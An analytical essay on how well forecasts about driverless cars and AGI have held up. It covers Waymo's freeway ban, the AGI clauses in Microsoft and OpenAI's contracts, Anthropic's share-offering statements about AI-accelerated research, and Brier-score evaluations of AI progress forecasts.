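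In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the Department of Motor Vehicles found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after cars repeatedly drove into construction zones and one tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. It said that nobody had been hurt. The ban and an 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes can both be justified, because the injury figures leave out cars that enter a closed lane and hit nothing.

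Brin had mentioned the same weakness in 2012, when he said Google's software required the driver to take over in construction zones. Construction zones were still causing problems fourteen years and hundreds of millions of miles later. By the end of November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls and did not yet have a fix for one of them.

### One city, any road or your own car

Whether the forecasters were right depends on what they are supposed to have forecast.

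| Meaning of "driverless cars are here" | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anyone can take a driverless taxi in part of one city | True since 2020 |
| Driverless taxis work in many large cities | True, mostly because of Waymo |
| They use freeways as well as streets | True in a few areas from late 2025, with interruptions; now paused |
| They can go wherever a human driver can | Not true |
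| You can buy a car and sleep while it drives you anywhere | Not true of any car from the five companies |
| City dwellers have mostly given up their own cars | Not remotely true |

Even before Waymo paused its US freeway operations, it offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Tesla is furthest from the private car that Musk promised. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) reports that the company may deliver its Cybercab to private buyers this year, before they can use it. The car has no pedals or steering wheel, so buyers could not drive it themselves.

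The half a million rides are hard to reconcile with the view that driverless cars are all hype. That view seemed fair in October 2022, when Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo. Shares in Aurora, another developer, had fallen about 80 per cent that year, and a Ford executive called a robotaxi for dense cities "harder than putting a man on the moon" (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022, *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI*). But anyone who concluded then that the technology did not work would have been badly wrong within four years.

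But the optimists promised dates, numbers and a change in how people live, and a taxi service in some American cities fulfils little of that. Waymo has recorded 271 million miles in total, about as many as Americans drive in 45 minutes. Zimmer argued against Musk that driverless cars would arrive in shared fleets rather than as private property. He has been right about that so far, but his dates and quantities were badly wrong.

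The gap between a demonstration and a dependable service explains much of the confusion. In 2015 Google sent a blind man through Austin alone in a car without a steering wheel. The public got its first driverless rides five years later, and the service took about another six years to reach half a million rides a week. Expecting the service soon after seeing the 2015 ride was an understandable mistake, since one successful trip is almost no evidence that the next hundred thousand will succeed.

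### The companies that left

Waymo is easy to remember because it survived. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020. Lyft sold its own in 2021, the year most of its rides were supposed to be driverless. Four years later, Lyft's current chief executive wrote that the revolution "will not happen overnight" (Risher (2025), in *Motoring down the AV superhighway*). Ford wrote off $2.7 billion on Argo, and Apple abandoned its car project in 2024.

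In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis (GM, 2024). Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 and brought in less than $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. GM blamed the time and money needed to expand and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market". Robotaxis would not have a competitive market if the technology had failed, so Cruise's closure was partly a result of Waymo's progress.

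Of the five companies in the table of promises, one now runs a large driverless service, Tesla runs a small one, and three have left the field. Suppose that in 2017 an investor had given each company a 20 per cent chance of running a large service by 2026. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed was 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. The true probability would have been lower, because all five faced the same technical problem and their chances were therefore not independent. Still, the investor could have doubted each company's promise and reasonably expected that at least one would succeed.

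## Artificial general intelligence as a promise to investors and governments

Companies that promise AGI have raised far more money than companies that promised driverless cars, even though they don't agree on what AGI is. The driverless-car companies at least roughly agreed on what they were promising. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing power by November 2026. That is about nine times Ford's figure for the whole driverless-car industry.

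### The founding promises

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, and Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin made it the title of a 2007 book. The term was still obscure in 2010, when Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London to build AGI. They had no product, but investors including Peter Thiel and Elon Musk backed them. In 2014 Google bought the company, reportedly for more than $500 million.

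The sale gave DeepMind computers and salaries that few start-ups could afford. The founders' promise had brought in a great deal of money, but it placed only a weak duty on Google. Google agreed to their request for an ethics board to oversee how it used their technology, but never published the board's membership. The founders then spent years seeking more independence and gave up in 2021.

Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in December 2015, partly because they feared that Google would control AGI. They set it up as a nonprofit and announced $1 billion in pledges, of which about $130 million arrived as donations. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) credits OpenAI with making the term respectable among companies, investors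 and journalists in 2018.

The charter also made an unusual commitment that OpenAI would stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and help it, if that project came close to AGI first. This would typically apply when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival qualified, and so far it has not stopped competing with anyone.

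Donations could not pay for the computers OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 it created a company that could take investment. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. The cap was meant to limit profit, but by setting it that high, OpenAI also signaled to investors that it thought a hundredfold return was possible.

### A contract that turned on AGI

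Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and announced a $10 billion partnership in January 2023. In return, it could use OpenAI's technology and sell products based on it, as long as the technology fell short of AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. Excluding AGI was meant to keep the most powerful systems out of commercial use, but it gave the partners opposite interests. OpenAI could escape some of its obligations by declaring AGI early, so Microsoft had reason to want a strict definition.

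Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profits are far easier to check than whether a machine outperforms people at most work, but they don't measure the same thing. Apple made more than $100 billion in its 2025 financial year without AGI, mostly by selling phones.

A profit test also makes the date of AGI depend on prices. Suppose OpenAI made a profit of $5 billion a year and that figure doubled annually. It would pass $100 billion in a little over four years. If cheaper rivals held profit growth to 50 per cent a year, it would take more than seven years, even if OpenAI's systems improved just as fast.

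In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032 whether or not AGI had been achieved, and would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The AGI clause, which was intended to protect the public from a commercial partner, now mainly determined when some payments would stop.

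Microsoft and OpenAI have since moved further apart. In April 2026 they agreed to new terms that left room for other partnerships (Dellinger, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main*). *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that these terms also let Microsoft compete directly with OpenAI. By late July Microsoft had given up exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products (Malik, 2026, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*).

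### How a definition moves a date

The definitions in use differ both in what they require and in who decides.

| AGI is a system that... | Who decides | What could move the date |
|---|---|---|
| outperforms people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board, joined by a panel under the 2025 terms | What share counts as "most", and whether manual work counts |
| can earn at least $100 billion in profits | Accountants | Prices, costs and competition |
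| can do every intellectual task a person can | Nobody in particular | One stubborn task |
| handles a very wide range of topics and tasks, even with mistakes | Nobody in particular | Nothing: supporters of this definition said in 2023 that AGI had arrived |

Suppose AI could do 30 per cent of paid work by value in 2026 and gained eight percentage points a year. AGI would arrive in 2029 if "most" means more than half, and in 2034 if it means 90 per cent. Two forecasters using the same charter and data could therefore disagree by five years.

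Wording strongly affects experts' forecasts. In a 2017 survey led by Katja Grace, AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Other researchers in the same survey were asked about automating every occupation, and they gave a 50 per cent chance of that within 122 years. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two answers should have been close.

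OpenAI's latest date depends on what the company counts as AGI. In September 2026 TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported that the company's executives considered themselves 80 per cent of the way to AGI and expected to have an internal AGI system by the end of the year. That deadline is less than four weeks away. But outsiders cannot test an internal system, and the 80 per cent figure means little unless OpenAI explains what it is measuring, so announcing success on 31 December might not change many sceptics' minds.

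### Data centres and governments

Data-centre contracts have turned the promise of AGI into obligations to pay by set dates. Anthropic's commitments include about $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026). If the company spread its full $895.4 billion in commitments evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion.

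Unlike the sponsors in van Lente's membrane case, these suppliers expect payment whether or not the promise comes true. But Anthropic could pay them without achieving AGI if enough people buy what it already sells. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

Governments have mostly offered political support and attention. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended acquiring AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. Two months later President Trump hosted the launch of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. Trump endorsed the plan, but the partners still had to raise the money. In return they promised hundreds of thousands of American jobs, a promise that will be easier to check than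 the promise of AGI.

Forecast dates for AI have also entered public budgeting. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that AI was expected to approach human reasoning the following year. She said officials negotiating the previous budget had thought this would happen around 2050. A group of scientists later asked her to withdraw the statement. Her forecast could still influence how officials planned spending, even though "approach human reasoning" is too vague to score for accuracy.

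Governments have responded differently to warnings. In 2023 Britain committed £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI and hosted a summit at which leading companies made a voluntary commitment to let governments test new models before release. In November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and called for AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Such limits could help a leading company by holding back its rivals, but they would also restrict what that company could build.

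### Are the promises too vague to check?

Belsunces Gonçalves examined statements by AI leaders and investors, including blog posts, interviews, company documents and testimony to the US Senate. Belsunces Gonçalves describes AGI as a case of "deep hype", long-lasting exaggeration built on promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but deep hype can continue because nobody knows exactly what AGI is, when it is due, how it will make money or who will control it. Investors can keep hoping, and promoters can say that AGI is close enough to need money now but too far away for anyone to judge them yet.

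This explains some statements very well, such as Altman's in September 2024 that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might be "a few thousand days" away. If "a few thousand" means anything from 2,000 to 9,000, the date falls between 2030 and 2049. Superintelligence could arrive at either end of that range, nearly 20 years apart, without Altman having to withdraw the statement.

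It fits other statements in the paper less well. In 2011 Legg gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said it could arrive as early as 2026, and in 2025 Hassabis said it would begin to happen in 2030. The definitions are loose, but the dates are close enough that a forecaster could be embarrassed by a wrong one, and there is a record of how well such forecasts have done. Belsunces Gonçalves describes AGI as an "ever-receding" horizon, but nobody in the paper's list of predictions moves a date back, as fusion forecasters did for decades. To show that the AGI date also recedes, researchers would have to measure how far it slips over many years.

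The paper also suggests that predicted dates often follow funding rounds, but it does not test this. An easy test would be to list every prediction a chief executive made and check whether the dates moved closer before the company raised money. The paper's account of how warnings reached governments wrongly places an open letter calling for a pause in AI development six days after Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023. The letter came out about eight weeks before the testimony.

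Belsunces Gonçalves's claim that AGI is "almost entirely speculative" is the hardest to defend. By late 2026 AI systems had proved major open theorems, and Anthropic was earning $17 billion a quarter. Belsunces Gonçalves could reply that these are achievements of AI, which the paper treats as real, rather than of AGI. That is fair, since a system can prove theorems and still be unable to run a kitchen. But any route to AGI would include results like these, so they are evidence that at least part of the promise was sound. "Almost entirely speculative" still describes other promises, such as Altman's "post-scarcity abundance" and Hassabis's hope that people will colonise the galaxy.

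### Two essays from 2024

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compared only two texts, but much more closely. Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, published on 23 September 2024, is about 1,000 words long. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that October, is about ten times as long. Barkett found that although Altman's style was prophetic and Amodei's scientific, both men made the same four moves.

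Altman and Amodei both distance themselves from hype but make enormous predictions. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then describes curing most diseases and doubling the human lifespan. Both men present AGI as the next stage of history, although it depends on choices that companies and investors make. Altman sums up years of disputed research and spending as "deep learning worked". Both acknowledge risks, but these do not alter their conclusions. They also describe a future that requires companies like theirs, while hardly mentioning sales or shareholders.

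Barkett thinks this similarity comes partly from the companies' position, since rivals would normally try to sound different. That is plausible, but two essays are a very small sample, and there is no comparison with an AI company that writes differently. Altman and Amodei had also worked together at OpenAI and seen much of the same evidence. Two people who sincerely expected the same future might well describe it in similar ways.

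An omission also weakens one of Barkett's examples. Amodei predicted that AI could speed up biology at least tenfold, delivering 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, and said he was open to much larger gains. Barkett treats these numbers as decoration that makes a vision feel calculated. But the quotation leaves out Amodei's reasons for doubting that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, such as the time animal experiments take. These reasons limit the prediction, as Barkett says a genuine qualification should.

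Barkett acknowledges that the comparison shows how the essays work as texts, but not whether readers believed them, and does not claim that Altman and Amodei are wrong about AGI. The essays would contain the same four moves whether deep learning stopped improving tomorrow or every disease disappeared by 2035. Close reading can therefore explain what makes the essays persuasive, but evidence about feasibility has to come from the performance of the systems.

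### Why gloomy stories spread

Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, looks to the competition for attention to explain why companies building AI warn that it might cause disaster, when promises about technology are usually optimistic. The number of stories keeps growing but people have no more time to read them, so a new technology needs a striking story. Audétat argues that by about 2010, promises to cure cancer and stop ageing had become too optimistic to be credible, and stories of "disruption" replaced them.

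The main example is a 2013 study in which the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how easily computers could take over 702 American occupations. They found that 47 per cent of jobs were at high risk. They were estimating what might become technically possible and did not predict how many jobs would disappear. A few months later, a headline announced that 47 per cent of all jobs "will be automated by 2034". By 2017, a Swiss teenager was telling Audétat that school was useless because robots would do everything.

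More cautious work received much less attention. In 2014 the Pew Research Center published experts' views that new jobs might balance the losses, and Audétat found that it had almost no impact in the media. A later OECD report estimated that only 9 per cent of American jobs were at risk. But Audétat did not count hopeful and gloomy stories or compare how far each kind spread. The 47 per cent figure may have spread because it was precise and surprising, and a promise with the same qualities might have spread just as well.

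Audétat thought that the excitement had ended in March 2018, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian and the scandal over Facebook users' data broke. The paper was submitted to the journal on 31 October 2022, 30 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT and a much larger wave of excitement began. That wave came from a product people could try for themselves, which an account based on storytelling would not have led anyone to expect.

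Warnings about AI can serve a company by making its product sound powerful and its leaders look responsible, and they may lead to rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow. But people with nothing to sell also make them. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped to create modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. That year Eliezer Yudkowsky, who runs no AI company, wanted governments to shut down the most advanced projects, which would ruin the companies that supposedly benefit from such warnings. Belsunces Gonçalves groups Yudkowsky with technologists who reject democratic regulation, but that description hardly fits someone asking governments for a ban.

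### The expectation in Anthropic's share offering

An American company must file a registration statement, called a Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced its filing on 26 October. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how, over the next two weeks, the company rewrote a passage about AI that speeds up AI research.

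| Filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred" |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its "overall rate of progress" and the models it expected to build |

The last version added that Anthropic had not based this decision on what it had observed from current models. One day earlier, the company had said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about one model and the later one was about the pace of research as a whole.

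Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold. The company meets it if it builds models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also does so if it comes to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress, provided that AI is plausibly responsible for much of the increase and that the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. If the effective computing power behind AI normally grows ninefold a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) a year at the doubled rate.

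In securities law, an expectation is harder to challenge than a statement of fact. The 1995 law that protects companies' forecasts does not cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic has less protection than Celera's owner had for its press release. Buyers can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the filing without proving that the company meant to deceive. But under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. If the acceleration never came, investors would have to show that Anthropic did not expect it, or had left out important facts about the basis for that expectation.

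Anthropic would also have taken a legal risk by leaving "may imminently meet" in the filing once it had decided that it had met the threshold. Courts have found some warnings misleading because a company said that something "may" happen when it already had. The SEC has not endorsed the forecast. Anthropic had to tell buyers on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that no regulator had judged the document's accuracy.

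In the safety policy, the expectation serves as an early warning, because test results show how fast research was moving some time ago and a company that waited for them might act too late. Anthropic has met the threshold and plans to record and monitor all its critical AI development, carry out ambitious security research and test its models' behaviour more thoroughly. If a risk report covering such models is heavily redacted, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment publicly.

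The policy does not require Anthropic to stop. In February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to pause if its models' abilities far outstripped its safety research (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). It now promises to delay development only if it clearly leads its competitors and cannot make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and it could resume if it lost that lead. As a public benefit corporation, it must also balance shareholders' profits against the interests of other people its work affects, which allows its directors to slow down but doesn't oblige them to.

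Investors can take the same statement from a company as a warning or as good news. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. A buyer might think Anthropic would be worth $5 trillion if it closed the loop and $1 trillion otherwise. If Anthropic's statement raises the buyer's estimate of the chance of success from 10 to 20 per cent, the buyer's expected value for the company rises from $1.4 trillion to $1.8 trillion. Another buyer might read the same statement, fear an accident or a government ban, and offer less.

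On 17 November Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees. It had no public share price before the offering, so nobody can measure how investors reacted on the day the sentence appeared. The money at stake does not show that the expectation was insincere, because admitting to a safety threshold also invites regulators to intervene.

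Outsiders have no way to check what Anthropic told investors about its future models. Zinner notes that the company did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic's redactions also prevented METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, from publishing the company's forecasts for future models. Anthropic says such details could help other developers move faster. It could still give an outside evaluator a sealed forecast of how capable its models will be by a certain date, and let the evaluator publish it once that date has passed.

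## How forecasts of AI progress have scored since 2020

A sealed forecast from Anthropic would be valuable because people could later open and check it. Forecasters have published checkable claims about AI for years, and the target dates for many of those claims have passed.

Since 2020, forecasters have predicted test scores, company revenues and specific achievements, such as a gold medal in a mathematics contest. A forecast resolves when its outcome is publicly known, and most forecasts of AGI itself have not resolved. Someone who said in 2011 that AGI would probably arrive by 2028 may still be right, and so may someone who now says 2050. A forecaster's good record on test scores is only indirect evidence for their AGI date.

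Resolved questions are also a skewed sample, because questions about the near future resolve first. Open Philanthropy (2023) reviewed 111 questions about AI that it had commissioned in 2019 from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Only 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, and some of the questions were about events more than six years away.

### How to score a probability

Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance is not simply right if it happens and wrong if it doesn't. Researchers often use the Brier score, which compares the probability p with the outcome o. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

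Brier score = (p − o)²

A perfect forecast has a Brier score of 0, and the worst possible one has a score of 1. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average would have done better by answering 50 per cent to every question.

In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Three years earlier, superforecasters (people selected for a strong measured record in forecasting tournaments) had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and specialists in AI had given it 8.6 per cent. Their scores were:

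- Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95
- AI specialists: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

Both are very poor, but one question proves little. Even if a forecaster's 2.3 per cent estimates are perfectly calibrated, about one in 43 of those events will happen.

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 30 per cent chance. Reporting 30 per cent gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Reporting 10 per cent to look cautious gives a worse score of 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25. A chief executive who says that something "may" happen soon faces no similar penalty, because the formula requires a numerical probability.

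### The 2022 tournament

The olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject specialists answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. Four of those 38 concerned AI test results, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

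| Test | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU: multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY: questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters averaged 9.7 per cent and specialists 24.6 per cent. These misses are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because a better language model tends to raise all these scores at once.

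The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what superforecasters had expected and a sixtieth of what specialists had. The superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress therefore did not come from a general distrust of new technology.

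Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. Nagy and colleagues got good results from similar rules for the cost of solar panels and other products.

Participants in the tournament also estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1 per cent and specialists at 9 per cent, although only five specialists answered. The specialists had forecast results on AI tests more accurately, but the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their views of the risks by 2100, so the accuracy scores are little help in choosing between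 long-range opinions.

### What AI researchers expected

Katja Grace's 2017 survey of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences used answers from 2016. Further surveys of this group followed in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in 2023, with 2,778. All three had separate questions about tasks and occupations.

| Survey | Even odds that machines outperform people at every task | Even odds that machines could fully automate every occupation |
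|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The predicted date for tasks barely changed in six years, then came 13 years closer in one year, after ChatGPT appeared. Some of that change may reflect who answered. The predicted date for fusion, by contrast, kept moving further away. The two columns are still decades apart. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests combining the two kinds of answer into a single estimate, which is simpler but hides how much the answers depend on the question's wording.

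None of these dates has arrived, but one forecast from a December 2024 survey already looks much too late. More than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

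### Todd's scorecard

That survey result appears in Todd (2026), the broadest recent attempt to score AI forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened by October. Benjamin Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Many of the questions came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Todd joined in August 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry,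 academia and other fields, and also surveys superforecasters and members of the public.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, higher than most | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above every group's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most people 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | Over 3 hours by spring 2026 |
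| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most people 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July, by Todd's count |

The most striking miss was on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd expected models to score 97 per cent in 2030, but they came within three points of that more than three years early.

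Todd offers two explanations. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last, so Todd guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd thought in percentage points rather than ratios. When a score doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, the equivalent gain for a model at 10 per cent takes it to 20, not 12. Todd says later forecasts, made after correcting both errors, were more accurate.

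Other forecasters did well on the same test over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey that asked for predictions of scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The forecasts were also about right for a test of AI research skills, but 13 points too low for simple computer use and 20 points too low for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. "Almost everyone" in Todd's title is therefore too strong, although the errors lean towards underestimating AI.

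The choice of questions favours that result. Tests such as FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro measure mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest and a computer can mark the answers. Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and they were right. Cautious forecasters would have scored very well if the scorecard had asked five questions about unemployment and one about mathematics. Todd had publicly argued for early AGI and so had a reason to welcome the scorecard's conclusion, but is open about this and reports personal misses, such as giving only a 7 per cent chance to a major mathematical breakthrough by the end of 2027. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), another forecaster's progress report on ten predictions, at least one had also proved too cautious by August, because models had finished two Pokémon games.

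On at least one question, superforecasters expected faster AI progress than experts or the public did. LEAP asked when AI would beat top human forecasters on ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In July 2026, the institute that runs the test announced that the best AI systems were probably level with superforecasters. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, agrees in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they are close. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024 and that nobody has run a live contest since. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so both sides have an interest in the answer, but its objection is fair.

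### Does the revenue result survive?

Annualised revenue is one month's sales multiplied by twelve. In September 2026, newspapers reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $70 billion. The next month, Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the true figure was $50 billion. KSL published the same correction from Reuters in *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*.

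The extra $20 billion came from an attempt to match Anthropic's accounting. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service, Anthropic can count the whole $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's share as a cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods follow American accounting rules.

Subtracting $20 billion from Todd's July total would leave $80 billion, below the $90 billion that superforecasters expected for December. The higher figure circulated in September, so the July total may not have included it. Still, the claim that revenue passed the forecast by July is now doubtful.

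The forecast was still too low. Todd estimates Anthropic's annualised revenue in September at around $65 billion, which makes a total of $115 billion with OpenAI's corrected $50 billion. The two companies use different accounting methods, but only Anthropic's sales through partners need adjusting, and the adjustment would have to remove more than $25 billion, or 38 per cent of all its sales, to bring the total below $90 billion. If both companies used Anthropic's method, the total would be about $135 billion. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies at the end of the year looks much too high on either method.

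### What the company leaders said

Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months actually happened in six to 18 months. This could mean that events come up to a year later than leaders say, or that they take up to three times as long. Both readings give the same range for a six-month forecast, but if leaders forecast AGI in three years, the first implies a wait of up to four years and the second up to nine.

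The table lists some of their best-known dated claims. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist, appears because his date influenced many of the others.

| Speaker and date | Wording | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1999 | "The majority of text is created using continuous speech recognition" | 2009 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | Bet against "By 2029 no computer… will have passed the Turing Test" | 2029 | Open |
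| Shane Legg, 2011 | Human-level AGI, with "a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025" | No single deadline | Open; his most likely year has passed |
| Dario Amodei, August 2023 | In an hour's talk, "like a generally well educated human"; "could happen in two or three years" | 2025–2026 | Largely met for conversation |
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | 2025 | Missed |
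| Sam Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | 2025 | Disputed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed for software in general |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In 12 months "we may be" where AI writes "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Missed for software in general |
| Demis Hassabis, March 2025 | "over the next five to 10 years" we will "start to move towards" AGI | 2030–2035 | Open, and too vague to score |
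| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 will likely bring "systems that can figure out novel insights" | 2026 | Met |
| Musk, June 2025 | Superintelligence "may happen this year", if not "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not met, with less than four weeks left |

Amodei's claim about code shows how much the scope of a forecast matters. In October 2025 he said it had come true inside Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. But his original sentence did not limit the claim to AI companies, and it did not match the work of a programmer at an ordinary bank in September 2025. The claim was wrong as most listeners understood it, though it reasonably described where the most advanced users were heading.

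Amodei's 2023 claim caused the opposite confusion. A commenter on Todd's March 2025 article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, remembered it as a promise of something that sounded a lot like AGI in two to three years. But Amodei was describing how a model would seem to someone who talked to it for an hour or so. A model can pass that test and still be unable to run a project for a month.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades forecasts much more harshly than Todd does. By September it had settled five well-known predictions and found only one correct, the olympiad gold medal. The four misses were Amodei's 90 per cent prediction, Musk's prediction for 2025, Altman's prediction about agents and an older prediction that radiologists would become obsolete. The Ledger says it collects the loudest predictions. These are likely to be more extreme than the rest,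 so its 20 per cent success rate doesn't describe company leaders' forecasts as a whole.

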